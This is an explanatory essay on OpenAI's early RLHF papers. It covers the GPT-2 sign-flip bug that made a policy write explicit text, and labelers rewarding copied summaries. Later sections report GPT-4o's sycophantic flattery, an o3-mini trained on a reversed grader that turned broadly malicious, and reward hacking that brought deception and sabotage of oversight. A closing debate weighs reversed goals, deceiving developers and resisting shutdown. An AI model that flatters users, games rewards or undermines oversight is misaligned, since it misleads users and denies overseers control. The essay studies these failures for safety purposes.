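# Practical lessons from OpenAI's early RLHF papers, including the GPT-2 sign-flip bug

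## What did the two papers do, and how does training from human preferences work?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. People compare several outputs, a second model learns to predict which one they will choose, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) then shifts the first model toward outputs that the second model scores highly. The method became famous with ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as one part of post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw text predictor into a useful product. In the other parts, the model learns by imitating example answers and by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

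Two OpenAI papers worked out much of the early method for training language models from human preferences. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, then OpenAI's language model, on four writing tasks and reported both what worked and what went wrong. A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to one of those tasks with larger models and a different way of working with labelers, the people paid to choose the better output. Six of the second paper's nine authors had also written the first. One of the six, Paul Christiano, led OpenAI's Reflection team, which produced the second paper.

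The motive was safety research. Earlier work on learning from human preferences, including Christiano's own from 2017, had used Atari games and simulated robots. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes the aim as bringing safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans". Two proposals for supervising stronger AI systems depended on this step because they require language: amplification, in which AI assistants help a person judge work too hard to judge alone, and debate, in which models argue in front of a human judge.

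Another, more practical reason was that nobody can write down a formula for a good summary. The usual automatic score, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written reference summary from the dataset, which is a rough measure of quality. Training a model only to imitate human text is also a problem because, as Stiennon and colleagues point out, the imitation objective doesn't distinguish between making up a fact and picking the wrong synonym.

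### Models and tasks

The 2019 team used the version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Two of the four tasks were about style. The model had to continue a short book excerpt in a positive and happy way for one task, and with vivid physical description for the other. The other two tasks were to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, whose writers had added their own short summaries ("too long; didn't read"), and CNN and Daily Mail news articles from the CNN/DM dataset.

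In 2020 the team used larger models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. It trained them on TL;DR alone and used CNN/DM to test whether the skill carried over. Lengths below are in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes.

| Task | Input | Output | Comparisons for the main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment (2019) | Book excerpt, 32 to 64 tokens | 24 tokens | 5,000, best of four |
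| Vivid description (2019) | Book excerpt, 32 to 64 tokens | 24 tokens | 5,000, best of four |
| TL;DR (2019) | Reddit post, up to 500 tokens | Up to 75 tokens | 60,000, best of four |
| CNN/DM (2019) | News article, up to 500 tokens | Up to 75 tokens | 60,000, best of four |
| TL;DR (2020) | Reddit post, up to 512 tokens | Under 48 tokens | About 65,000, better of two |

The starting model, written ρ, also differed between the papers. In 2019, the main summarization runs started from the original GPT-2, with no training on summaries. For the style tasks, the team first trained GPT-2 further on books. In 2020, the starting model had already learned to imitate Reddit writers' own summaries before the team used any labelers' choices.

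### The training loop

The loop begins with the starting model generating four outputs for an input x, such as a Reddit post. A labeler reads the post and picks the best output, and this choice is called a comparison. Ziegler and colleagues settled on four options so that the labeler could judge several outputs after reading the post only once. They had first tried asking for ratings from 1 to 10, but gave that up because good labelers used the scale differently, scores drifted as the model changed, and careless labelers could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy when most ratings were a 7 or an 8.

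The comparisons then train the reward model, r, which takes an input and an output and returns a single number. It starts as a copy of ρ with a new final layer, so it already has whatever ρ has picked up about language. Training adjusts it to make this quantity small:

loss(r) = −E[ log( exp(r(x, y_b)) / Σ_i exp(r(x, y_i)) ) ]

Here y_b is the output the labeler chose, the sum runs over all four outputs, and E is the average over the collected comparisons. The fraction is the probability that the reward model gives to the labeler's choice. The loss falls as the chosen output's score rises relative to the others. If all four outputs score the same, the probability is 0.25 and the loss is about 1.39. If the chosen output scores 1 and the rest score 0, the probability is about 0.48 and the loss is about 0.74.

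The 2019 paper prints this formula without its minus sign. Anyone who minimized the printed version would train a reward model to put the labelers' favorites last. (This is a slip on the page, and a different one from the sign error in the team's code, which the next section covers.) The 2020 paper, with two summaries per comparison, has the sign right:

loss(r) = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_other) ) ]

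The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With two options, the first formula reduces to this one.

The last component is the policy, π, the language model that training is meant to improve. It also starts as a copy of ρ. The policy generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses the scores to update the policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between generating a batch of outputs and taking several training steps on that batch. These steps make choices more likely if they earned more reward than expected, and less likely otherwise. PPO also removes the incentive to change the probability of any choice by more than a set fraction, typically 20%, in one round, so that a single batch cannot badly damage the model.

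Training uses a reward model because people are too slow to judge every output. A 2019 run used two million outputs from the policy but at most 60,000 human comparisons. That is more than thirty outputs per comparison on summarization and four hundred on the style tasks. Because of this imbalance, an attempt to save computation by using one network for both the policy and the reward model failed. The reward model needed many passes over its small dataset to keep up with the policy, which made it overfit.

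### What the KL penalty is for

The policy does not train on the reward model's score alone. The full reward, in both papers, is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

The first term is the score, the reward model's estimate of how much a labeler would like output y. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty grows with the ratio of the output's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. The coefficient β scales the penalty.

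The 2019 team rescaled r so that its scores on the starting model's outputs had mean 0 and variance 1, which makes the penalty easy to interpret. With β = 0.1, the setting for CNN/DM, a summary that is 22,000 times likelier under the policy than under ρ (a log ratio of 10) loses one point, or one standard deviation of reward. On TL;DR, with β = 0.03, it loses 0.3. For the style tasks, runs with the same β had diverged from ρ by quite different amounts, so the team adjusted β during training, by at most 2% at a time, to keep the divergence near a target.

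The code applies the penalty to every token but adds the score only once, at the end of the output. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reproduces the 2019 system from OpenAI's released code, illustrates this with a three-token example. The example omits the minus sign in front of β, so as written it describes a bonus for drifting away from the original model instead of a penalty.

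Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for the penalty. It keeps some variety in the outputs, and it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. In the style tasks, it is also part of the task itself, because the labelers judged only mood or vividness and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, make the case more general. Without the penalty, the best possible policy puts all its probability on the single text with the highest reward, or on a handful of texts if they tie. This holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, so better labels would not cure it. With the penalty, the best policy has the form

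π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Training multiplies each text's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Gibberish starts with a probability so close to zero that it needs an enormous reward to become likely. A smaller β makes this factor grow faster, so the reward can override the starting model more easily.

The appendix to the 2019 paper has samples from policies trained without the penalty. The team replaced the labelers with a classifier trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, and used its ratings as the reward. One policy continued a love scene with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", with exclamation marks at both ends. It continued a quarrel about a dress and a conversation about an exploded aircraft with the same string. Another policy, trained with a bonus for variety in place of the penalty, produced slightly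 more varied gibberish ("Love this ride instantly tightly"). The classifier rated both policies' outputs as 99.97% likely to be positive.

### The style results

The method worked on both style tasks with few human comparisons. Labelers preferred continuations from the model tuned on 5,000 comparisons to those from the untuned model 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% of the time for vivid description. The test used 1,024 book excerpts, each judged by majority vote among three labelers. More data made no visible difference, as models trained on 20,000 comparisons won 52% and 53% of the time against those trained on 5,000. Labelers also preferred the model trained on human comparisons 77% of the time to one trained on the Amazon review classifier, which served as an automatic substitute for human choices.

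The judges came from the same pool of workers, supplied by Scale AI, whose choices had trained the models. Ziegler and colleagues themselves call this kind of evaluation "perilous" because it shows that the model has learned to please these labelers but doesn't show whether the labelers were judging the right thing. This is a small concern when the question is which continuation is happier, but it turned out to be serious for summaries, where the labelers rewarded copying.

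Hugging Face's reimplementation matched the learning curves of OpenAI's code almost exactly on both style tasks, although part of the original data was lost and Hugging Face had to substitute similar public datasets. Hugging Face found training on summarization slow and brittle, could not reproduce the copying behavior reported in the 2019 paper, and left summarization out.

### Collecting labels while the model trains

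The simplest way to run the loop is offline, collecting every label on outputs of the starting model ρ before training. As the policy drifts away from ρ, the reward model has to score texts unlike any that labelers compared, and its scores become less trustworthy just as training depends on them more.

The 2019 team collected labels online, sending fresh outputs of the current policy to Scale's labelers throughout a run. The labelers typically returned their choices in about 30 minutes, according to OpenAI. Of the labels to be gathered during training, 75% were due by the halfway point, and training paused whenever the labelers fell behind. The team trained the reward model once before policy training began and retrained it 19 times during the run, each time from scratch on all the labels collected so far.

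Online training was hard to operate because labeling, reward-model training and policy training ran interleaved as one distributed system, and a bug in any of them broke the entire run. Debugging was slow because the team could not work on one part by itself. They often had to switch back to offline training to find and fix a fault before going online again.

Quality control suffered most. Scale had half an hour to return an answer, which left little time to check it, and by the time the system flagged a poor worker, some of that worker's choices might already have been used to train the reward model. Scale also mixed in test questions with known answers, but these used outputs of the starting model, so they looked less like the real questions as the policy changed. The team often discovered a drop in data quality only after a run had ended, sometimes long after. They concluded that labels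 should be collected in large batches between rounds of training, as the 2020 team later did.

Online data collection wasn't worth the trouble for style, where labelers split their votes almost evenly between the online and offline models. For summarization, the evidence favors online collection but is too weak to firmly support the 2019 paper's claim that it is necessary for the best results. The paper's introduction reports that labelers prefer the online TL;DR model to the offline one 71% of the time, while its table of human evaluations gives 64% for the same comparison and 65% for CNN/DM. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" does not explain why the two TL;DR figures differ, but the table's is safer because it comes with a stated method.

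Labelers preferred the online model to the offline model 64% of the time. With 1,024 posts, the sampling error is only about 1.5 points, so the preference between these two models is real. Whether online training produces better models in general is harder to establish, because two runs of the same method can differ considerably and repeating runs with human labelers is expensive. In the same table, the TL;DR model trained on 60,000 comparisons won only 40% of the time against the one trained on 30,000, which "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" attributes to noise. That result is 10 points from an even split, nearly as large as the online model's 14-point advantage. ROUGE does not settle the question either. The two TL;DR models average 11.2 and 11.1, and the gap of about three points on CNN/DM may be "largely noise", according to a footnote.

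## How did a sign error produce fluent text of the worst kind?

While working on the 2019 paper, Ziegler and colleagues refactored their code, which means reorganizing it without intending to change what it does, and introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This reversed the goal of one training run. The run was meant to teach the model to continue book excerpts with positive sentiment, but the model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the excerpt. The team was asleep during training and noticed the problem only after the run had finished.

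The text became sexually explicit because of the labelers' instructions, which told them to treat "sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content" as strongly negative and not to choose it even if its attitude was positive. Labelers could still choose a gloomy continuation if the other three were gloomier, but they were not supposed to choose an explicit one over any alternative. A reward model trained on such choices should give explicit text its lowest scores, so a policy trained to minimize the score will produce explicit text.

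The paper describes labelers giving explicit text "very low ratings", although in the final method they only picked the best of four outputs. The bug may date from the earlier period when labelers rated outputs from 1 to 10, or the wording may be imprecise.

In popular retellings, a researcher deletes a single minus sign before going home for the night. Neither the paper nor OpenAI's blog post, which repeats the paper's paragraph about the bug almost word for word, includes that detail or the faulty code.

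### Why the text stayed fluent

A reversed reward normally produces gibberish, because of the KL penalty. The full reward is R = r − β log(π/ρ), and negating all of it gives

−R = −r + β log(π/ρ)

The second term is now a bonus for text that the starting model would almost never write. This bonus can easily exceed the reward model's score. GPT-2 picks each token from a vocabulary of 50,257, so the log probability of a random 24-token string under the starting model averages −260 or lower. With β = 0.3, a policy that always wrote one such string would typically earn a bonus of 78 points or more, while the reward model's scores on ordinary text have a standard deviation of 1. On the style tasks, where β is adjusted automatically, the problem would get worse, because each increase meant to keep the policy close to the starting model would instead enlarge the bonus for moving away from it.

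Ziegler and colleagues explain the fluent text by adding that the same bug "also flipped the sign of the KL penalty". Taken literally, this doesn't work. Negating the score and negating the penalty is the same as negating all of R, which gives gibberish. The explanation does work if the bug reversed the KL term inside the formula and then negated the total as well, so that the KL term flipped twice:

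−(r + β log(π/ρ)) = −r − β log(π/ρ)

The two flips cancel for the penalty, so the policy still loses reward for straying from ordinary prose. The score stays flipped, and training therefore pushes the policy toward the text that the reward model rates lowest.

This is a reconstruction. We can infer from the fluent, bad output which signs the policy ended up training on, but not which lines of code were responsible, because other mistakes can produce the same result. For example, if a team trained its reward model on the 2019 paper's misprinted formula, the KL penalty would be unaffected, and the policy would also learn to write fluent text that people dislike. The paper's remark about the KL penalty is the main reason to think that OpenAI's bug was different.

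### A toy case

The outcome depends heavily on which sign flips, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose β is 0.3 and the model can produce only four outputs, one of them gibberish.

| Output | Probability under ρ | Score r | Best policy, correct signs | Best policy, only r negated | −r − β log ρ (decides when all of R is negated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 0.6 | +2 | 99.9% | Under 0.01% | −1.8 |
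| Neutral | 0.399 | 0 | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 |
| Explicit | 0.001 | −3 | Almost 0 | 98.2% | 5.1 |
| Gibberish | 0.000000001 | −1 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 7.2 |

With correct signs, the best policy is proportional to ρ · exp(r/β). Cheerful text has a weight of 0.6 × exp(2/0.3), or about 471, compared with 0.399 for neutral text, so cheerful text gets nearly all the probability.

If only r changes sign, explicit text gains a factor of exp(3/0.3), or about 22,000. It started at one in a thousand, so its weight is now 22, while neutral text still has a weight of 0.399. The gibberish gains a factor of only 28, which is too little to matter for text that started at one in a billion. The 2019 bug followed this pattern, in which the penalty still rules out nonsense but a large enough score can make rare, fluent text dominant.

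Negating all of R penalizes variety in the policy's outputs, so the best policy puts all its probability on the single output with the largest −r − β log ρ. That output is gibberish, which scores 1 + 0.3 × 20.7 = 7.2, while explicit text scores 3 + 0.3 × 6.9 = 5.1. If only the KL term's sign flips, gibberish again scores highest, with 5.2 against 2.2 for cheerful text.

With all of R negated and β = 0.1, explicit text would beat gibberish in the toy example by 3.7 to 3.1. The example gives gibberish a probability of one in a billion, but real gibberish is much rarer, so explicit text would win in a real run only with a far smaller β.

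### How the team could have caught it

Ziegler and colleagues suggest borrowing the Andon cord from Toyota's factories, where any worker who sees a defect can pull it to call for help and, if necessary, stop the assembly line. Their version would let any labeler stop a training run. The suggestion implies that labelers were seeing the model's output while the researchers slept. The labelers had no way to object because Scale's system accepted only the number of the best continuation, so someone who received four obscene continuations of a harmless paragraph still had to choose one.

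Careful labeling would not have prevented the failure either. The more accurately people marked explicit text as bad, the better the reward model could recognize it, and the policy was being trained to maximize the negative of that model's score.

A cord that let any labeler halt training would have been cheap and would probably have worked here, because the fault was obvious to anyone who read the output. It would still need a rule for false alarms, since a single careless worker could halt an expensive run, and Scale was already filtering out such workers. It also works only when labelers dislike what they see, so it would not have stopped the copied summaries, which labelers preferred, or the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

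The team could have built an automatic alarm from parts it already had. In online runs, the system regularly sent labelers two outputs from the starting model and two from the current policy to measure the policy's win rate. That rate should start near 50% and rise. In the faulty run it should have dropped toward zero, because the instructions told labelers not to choose explicit text. A policy as good as the starting model would win 30 or fewer of 100 comparisons only about once in 25,000 tries, so even a small sample would justify stopping. The training code could already pause itself when labels arrived late, and a low win rate could have triggered the same pause.

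A test before the run would have been better still. The paper's mock sentiment task, run on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, used the Amazon review classifier in place of labelers, which gave the team a known reward to check against. Training directly on the classifier's score needs no human labels, and training with a reward model fitted to 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices worked nearly as well. The team could also estimate the best achievable reward at a given distance from the starting model, ρ, by drawing many continuations from ρ and reweighting them by exp(r/β). Repeating a short version of this test after every refactor would expose a reversed score, because the classifier's rating would fall instead of rising, and a reversed penalty, because the policy would move rapidly away from ρ.

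The reward that the policy trained on would have risen throughout the faulty run, so plotting it would not have revealed the bug. Only a plot of the reward model's raw score, logged before any signs or penalties were applied, would have shown it. Reading a dozen samples in the first hour would also have revealed the bug, without any software.

### Quieter errors

The sign flip was easy to see once someone looked. When Hugging Face rebuilt the 2019 system, it ran into details that are much harder to notice because training still appears to work. It did not run into the sign flip, and OpenAI's released code does learn the style tasks.

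The one suspected bug in that code is in how it shuffles the dataset. Training runs on eight GPUs, and each process has its own random seed so that they generate different text, but they all appear to shuffle the dataset with the same seed. If so, the processes could draw the same excerpts in the same order, making each batch less varied than intended. Hugging Face did not measure the effect, so it is unknown whether this affected any result in the paper.

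A larger problem appeared when Hugging Face moved the system from TensorFlow to PyTorch, two software libraries for training neural networks. Both include the optimizer Adam, which decides how far to adjust each parameter, but they place a small stabilizing constant at different points in its formula. With the same setting, PyTorch's version makes larger changes early in training. A line-by-line comparison of the two programs would not have revealed this, because both used the same optimizer with the same settings. After two passes of training, the policy had moved about six times as far from its starting point as under OpenAI's version, and PPO's limit on changes took effect 4.4 times as often. Training still worked with the small GPT-2, but with the largest, the KL divergence reached 17.5 in one sentiment run, against a target of 6.

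*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), by Hugging Face and academic partners, reproduces the 2020 paper and lists more than 20 such details. One is a common shortcut that uses the same token to mark the end of a text and to fill unused space. Training ignores the filler, so it ignores the end marker too, and the model often fails to learn when to stop. Another is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. It makes the probability of the same text vary from one calculation to the next, which corrupts the KL penalty and PPO's measure of how much the policy has changed.

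The 2024 paper also reports a typo in the 2020 paper, a missing square root in the formula for the reward model's random starting weights. The printed formula may be correct, because by the usual convention its second number is a variance. The square root is needed only if that number is a standard deviation.

To catch errors of this sort, Hugging Face compared intermediate numbers with those from OpenAI's program. In the 2024 work, it also trained every model from four random seeds and published the failures. These checks take far more effort than reading samples, but reading samples would not have revealed a misplaced constant in Adam.

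### Could a reversed goal be catastrophic?

Some writers on AI risk had worried about reversed goals before the GPT-2 bug. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, pointed out that an AI built to pursue an exact description of human values would pursue their opposite if a single sign were flipped. This could lead to what he calls a hyperexistential catastrophe, an outcome worse than a quick death for everyone. An AI with a less complete goal is also dangerous, but reversing that goal is unlikely to make it pursue what people would hate most.

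One fix Yudkowsky considers is to add a decoy term to the AI's goal that makes some harmless event, such as writing a certain string of characters on paper, the worst possible outcome. If the sign flipped, the AI would fill the universe with paper. He thinks this simple version fails because a capable AI would infer that nothing except the decoy term could cause the event, and would remove the term from any successor it built. A decoy event that would occasionally happen anyway might avoid this objection. He prefers to leave a full account of human values out of early systems, and to give outcomes worse than death the same "bad" label as death, so that the system contains no description of the worst case that a flipped sign could turn into a goal.

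The 2019 instructions did the reverse on a small scale by telling labelers to rate explicit text below everything else. Without that instruction, the faulty run might have produced only miserable prose. But in ordinary use, a model trained with the correct sign would then have been less strongly discouraged from producing explicit text.

The GPT-2 bug started an argument on online forums about whether the same could happen with a far more powerful system. Those who thought it very unlikely argued that developers would notice a reversed goal early, before the system had learned to deceive them or could resist being switched off. They added that most sign errors just produce a system that doesn't work. Those who were worried replied that a leading laboratory had already let such a run finish overnight, and that tests, careful programmers and monitoring all fail sometimes, occasionally together.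 Some worried most about a flip after deployment, for instance if someone changed the meaning of a database setting while the system was still learning. Participants guessed probabilities from about 1 in 30,000 to less than 1 in a million, but had no data to support either figure.

The reassuring argument is strongest for a system that starts from nothing and develops its abilities during the reversed training. GPT-2 could already write, and the bug only redirected that ability. Current language models also have broad knowledge and skills before reinforcement learning begins. This weakens the claim that a system with a reversed goal would have to be incompetent at first. The case for early detection mostly still holds, since GPT-2's output went wrong quickly and in plain view, but it depends on somebody watching.

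### Reversals on purpose

Researchers have since reversed objectives deliberately. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and colleagues (2022) changed a drug-design model to seek predicted toxicity instead of avoiding it. In under six hours it generated tens of thousands of candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review. Nobody synthesized or tested them, so the experiment shows how easily such a search can be redirected but provides little evidence of how toxic the new molecules would be. As with GPT-2, the system could find the worst outputs because its developers had trained it to recognize what to avoid.

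Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reported an experiment closer to the 2019 accident in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, in separate runs on health, law, car maintenance and computer code. They then asked the models 44 unrelated questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Many of the models gave malicious or unethical answers on subjects the training had not covered. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training. Some models' written reasoning mentioned a "bad boy persona".

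So a reversed grader in one narrow task could damage a modern model's behavior beyond that task. GPT-2 learned specifically what its reward model scored lowest, whereas o3-mini went from giving bad car advice to behaving badly in general. Wang and colleagues suggest that training strengthens a general "misaligned persona" already present in the model. Good behavior also seems to generalize, since OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding beneficial traits improved models' behavior more broadly.

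Faulty rewards do not always make a model broadly misaligned. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to exploit flaws in their rewards frequently but did not become broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real coding tasks and found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. A grader that consistently rewards wrong answers is more faulty than one that a model can sometimes fool, which may partly explain the difference.

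The 2025 work also suggests a way to detect misalignment without relying on labelers. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that rises when fine-tuning makes the model misaligned, sometimes before its sampled answers show any misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) proposes developing this into an "early warning system" for training runs. The misalignment was easy to undo in the case they tested. A GPT-4o model misaligned by training on insecure code returned to a misalignment score of zero after 30 training steps on 120 examples of secure code.

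## Why did labelers reward copying?

In the 2019 paper's other well-known failure, which involved no bug, the summarization models mostly learned to copy after training on 60,000 comparisons. On TL;DR, 71% of the sentences they wrote were copied word for word from the post, and on CNN/DM, 98% were copied word for word from the article.

Ziegler and colleagues call the models "smart copiers" because they varied what they copied. Across Reddit posts, 28% of summaries began with the post's first three words, but only 0.2% did when the post opened with "hi", "okay" or something similar. For news articles, the share fell from 78% to 1.4% when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". But GPT-2 already skipped such openings before it had any human feedback, so the labelers may not have taught it this.

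One article in the CNN/DM dataset is about Solar Impulse 2, a solar-powered plane stuck in China during an attempt to fly around the world. In the reference summary, the plane is stuck and "attempts to prove the power of renewable energy". The model instead copied two sentences from the article, one about how the plane "has been grounded by the weather in China" and one about how an overnight stop in Chongqing had turned into a stay of two and a half weeks. The copy is true, easy to read and arguably more useful, since the reference doesn't explain why the plane is stuck.

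Labelers preferred the copying models' summaries to the reference summaries 96% of the time on TL;DR and 84% on CNN/DM. They preferred lead-3, a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the source text, to the models' summaries 55% of the time on TL;DR and 60% on CNN/DM.

### How the team noticed

A small language model from 2019 should not have beaten human writers on 96% of Reddit posts, and the paper calls this result "worrisome". The team then counted the new sentences in each kind of summary, meaning those that did not appear in the source text. In the table, the supervised model is GPT-2 trained to imitate the reference summaries.

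| Summaries | New sentences (TL;DR, CNN/DM) | Accurate summaries out of 30 (TL;DR, CNN/DM) | How often the copying model beat them (TL;DR, CNN/DM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying model | 29%, 2.5% | 26, 29 | – |
| Untuned GPT-2 | 96%, 92% | 6, 6 | 96%, 91% |
| Supervised model | 97%, 84% | 8, 19 | 97%, 80% |
| Supervised model, then human feedback | 94%, 70% | 11, 20 | 80%, 74% |
| Human references | 99%, 97% | No count | 96%, 84% |
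| Lead-3 | None, by design | No count | 45%, 40% |

ROUGE scores also conflicted with the labelers' preferences. The copying model scored lower than the supervised model on both datasets, although labelers preferred the copying model by a wide margin.

In its blog post, OpenAI says the authors disagreed with the labelers and found the reference summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message.

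### Copying as the easiest way to be accurate

Copying has an advantage, because a sentence lifted from a text is usually still true. Ziegler et al. read summaries of 30 texts from each dataset and counted those that made only statements the text supported. The copying models passed on 26 of 30 texts from TL;DR and 29 of 30 from CNN/DM, while the supervised models passed on 8 and 19. The supervised models often swapped names or merged separate sentences into a false one. Thirty texts is a small sample, but chance would rarely produce gaps this wide. Someone who relied on one of these summaries without reading the original would be better off with the copied one.

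The first of the paper's two explanations is that copied sentences were accurate, so labelers tended to choose summaries that contained them. The only fault named in the TL;DR instructions was adding information that wasn't in the text. The CNN/DM instructions also named quotations that didn't match the article word for word. Neither set mentioned copying or asked for brevity. Untuned GPT-2 copied about 4% of its sentences on TL;DR and 8% on CNN/DM, and training on the labelers' choices made copying more common until it replaced other ways of summarizing.

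Data from Stiennon and colleagues (2020) supports this account. When comparing two summaries written by their smaller supervised model, labelers preferred the one that shared more text with the original post 58% of the time, and the researchers themselves did so 62% of the time. One would expect careful readers to mildly prefer copied text when a model's paraphrases are unreliable, so this preference is not a sign of careless work.

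### Copying as a shortcut

Accuracy alone doesn't explain why labelers preferred copies to the human-written references. If the references were also accurate, as the authors believed, they should have won much more than 4% of the time on TL;DR.

The second explanation is that labelers used copying as a quick test of quality. A labeler can easily spot a copied sentence, but checking a paraphrase requires reading the text and comparing the claims one by one. OpenAI describes the rule as "if the summary copies, then select it" and says labelers wanted to work as fast as possible. On TL;DR, labelers also agreed with one another somewhat more often than with the authors, which fits the labelers sharing a habit that the authors lacked.

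Still, the evidence for the shortcut is indirect. Neither the paper nor the blog post reports how long labelers took or what reasons they gave. If labelers had looked only for copying, lead-3 should have had its biggest advantage on TL;DR, where the trained model copied less. Instead, its advantage was bigger on CNN/DM, where the model copied almost everything. Differences between training runs could easily explain the five-point gap, but the result doesn't suggest that copying alone decided the labelers' choices. The case for a shortcut also depends heavily on the references being accurate, and the team published no count for them.

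### Why the labelers' verdict could not expose the problem

The same pool of labelers trained and judged the models, so a model that exploited their habits more fully would score higher. A majority vote of three labelers corrects one labeler's mistake but not a habit that all three share.

Scale's quality control could have reinforced the preference for copying, because the "correct" answers to its test questions were the ones that several trusted labelers had agreed on. If those labelers favored copies, workers who did the same would have scored better on the tests.

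The authors regularly labeled outputs themselves as an informal check on the models, but they were "epistemically uneasy" about publishing those numbers and reported only the accuracy check. Their caution is understandable, since researchers have a stake in their own results, but here their reading was more informative than thousands of votes from the labelers.

Ziegler and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the task. A summary can be accurate but miss the main point, or cover everything in clumsy prose. A labeler choosing among four flawed summaries must decide which flaw matters most, and honest labelers will disagree. That makes it hard to tell a careless labeler from one with different priorities. Averaging more labels reduces the noise but doesn't solve that problem.

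"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" suggests asking labelers to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it, instead of asking them to choose the best one. Two people may disagree about the worst flaw in a summary and still agree that each has named a real one. This would make labelers easier to check, although a written criticism takes longer to produce than a choice and is harder to turn into a reward.

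Later work gives this idea mixed support. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends replacing "high quality" with separate questions about whether an answer is accurate, complete and clearly written. It also warns that people under time pressure fall back on superficial features, and advises giving them an "unsure" option, which the 2019 labelers did not have. But *JudgmentBench* (2026) found that simple comparisons worked better than scoring against a rubric of explicit criteria, and took a median of 1.9 minutes instead of 4.7. Answer length accounted statistically for about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance. This isn't necessarily a bias, because the longer answers may have been better.

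### Were the labelers wrong?

In 2020, the team used different labelers and trained them closely, but they still preferred lead-3 to the reference summaries on CNN/DM. They rated lead-3 6.23 on average on a seven-point scale, against 5.54 for the references. Lead-3 was about 50% longer and could cover more, which explains part of the difference. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that lead-3 would average 5.68 at the references' length, still slightly ahead.

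The researchers suspected an error and checked 143 judgments. In 20 of them, labelers had rated lead-3 at least three points above the reference summary. Of those 20 reference summaries, 13 left out a key point of the article and 10 contained information missing from the article. The likely cause is that CNN/DM's reference summaries are highlights from the news sites, often written for someone who has already seen the headline, and the dataset leaves the headlines out. The researchers concluded that the labelers' judgments were reasonable.

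This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement a year earlier that the references were accurate, especially as most of the same people worked on both papers. Both views could be partly right if only a minority of the references were bad, but 20 cases out of 143 is only 14%, while in 2019 lead-3 beat the references on 89% of articles. Milder flaws in other references might account for some of the difference. For CNN/DM, the dataset explains much of why labelers rewarded copying, though probably not all of it.

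The labelers' preference for copying is difficult to defend on TL;DR, because Reddit posts often open with greetings and background. In 2019, labelers preferred lead-3 to the Reddit writers' own summaries 97% of the time. In 2020, simple copying baselines did poorly with human judges. The larger reward model trained on the new labels scored the reference above lead-3 56% of the time, and the smaller one did so 63% of the time.

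Better references explain some of this reversal. One 2019 reference, for a long post about a musician, reads in full "Emma music gud yes very love magic", and three copied sentences are better than that. The 2020 team removed summaries shorter than 24 tokens or longer than 48, along with some that contained profanity. But by its reward model's estimate, the odds of a labeler preferring a discarded summary were on average only about 1.6 times lower than for one it kept, which is a small difference compared with a record of 97 losses in 100.

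Most of the change on TL;DR therefore probably came from the labelers and what the team asked of them. In its 2020 instructions, the team explicitly asked for concise summaries. But because it changed the labelers, the instructions and the length limit all at once, the evidence cannot show how much of the 2019 result came from labelers cutting corners and how much from following incomplete instructions.

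### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. An update to GPT-4o, then the default model, made it sycophantic, so it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is useful, but users also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

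The checks before launch had much the same weakness as the 2019 evaluation. A small group of users tried the new version and liked it. The automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the good user results, and later called this "the wrong call". It began restoring an earlier version three days after the release.

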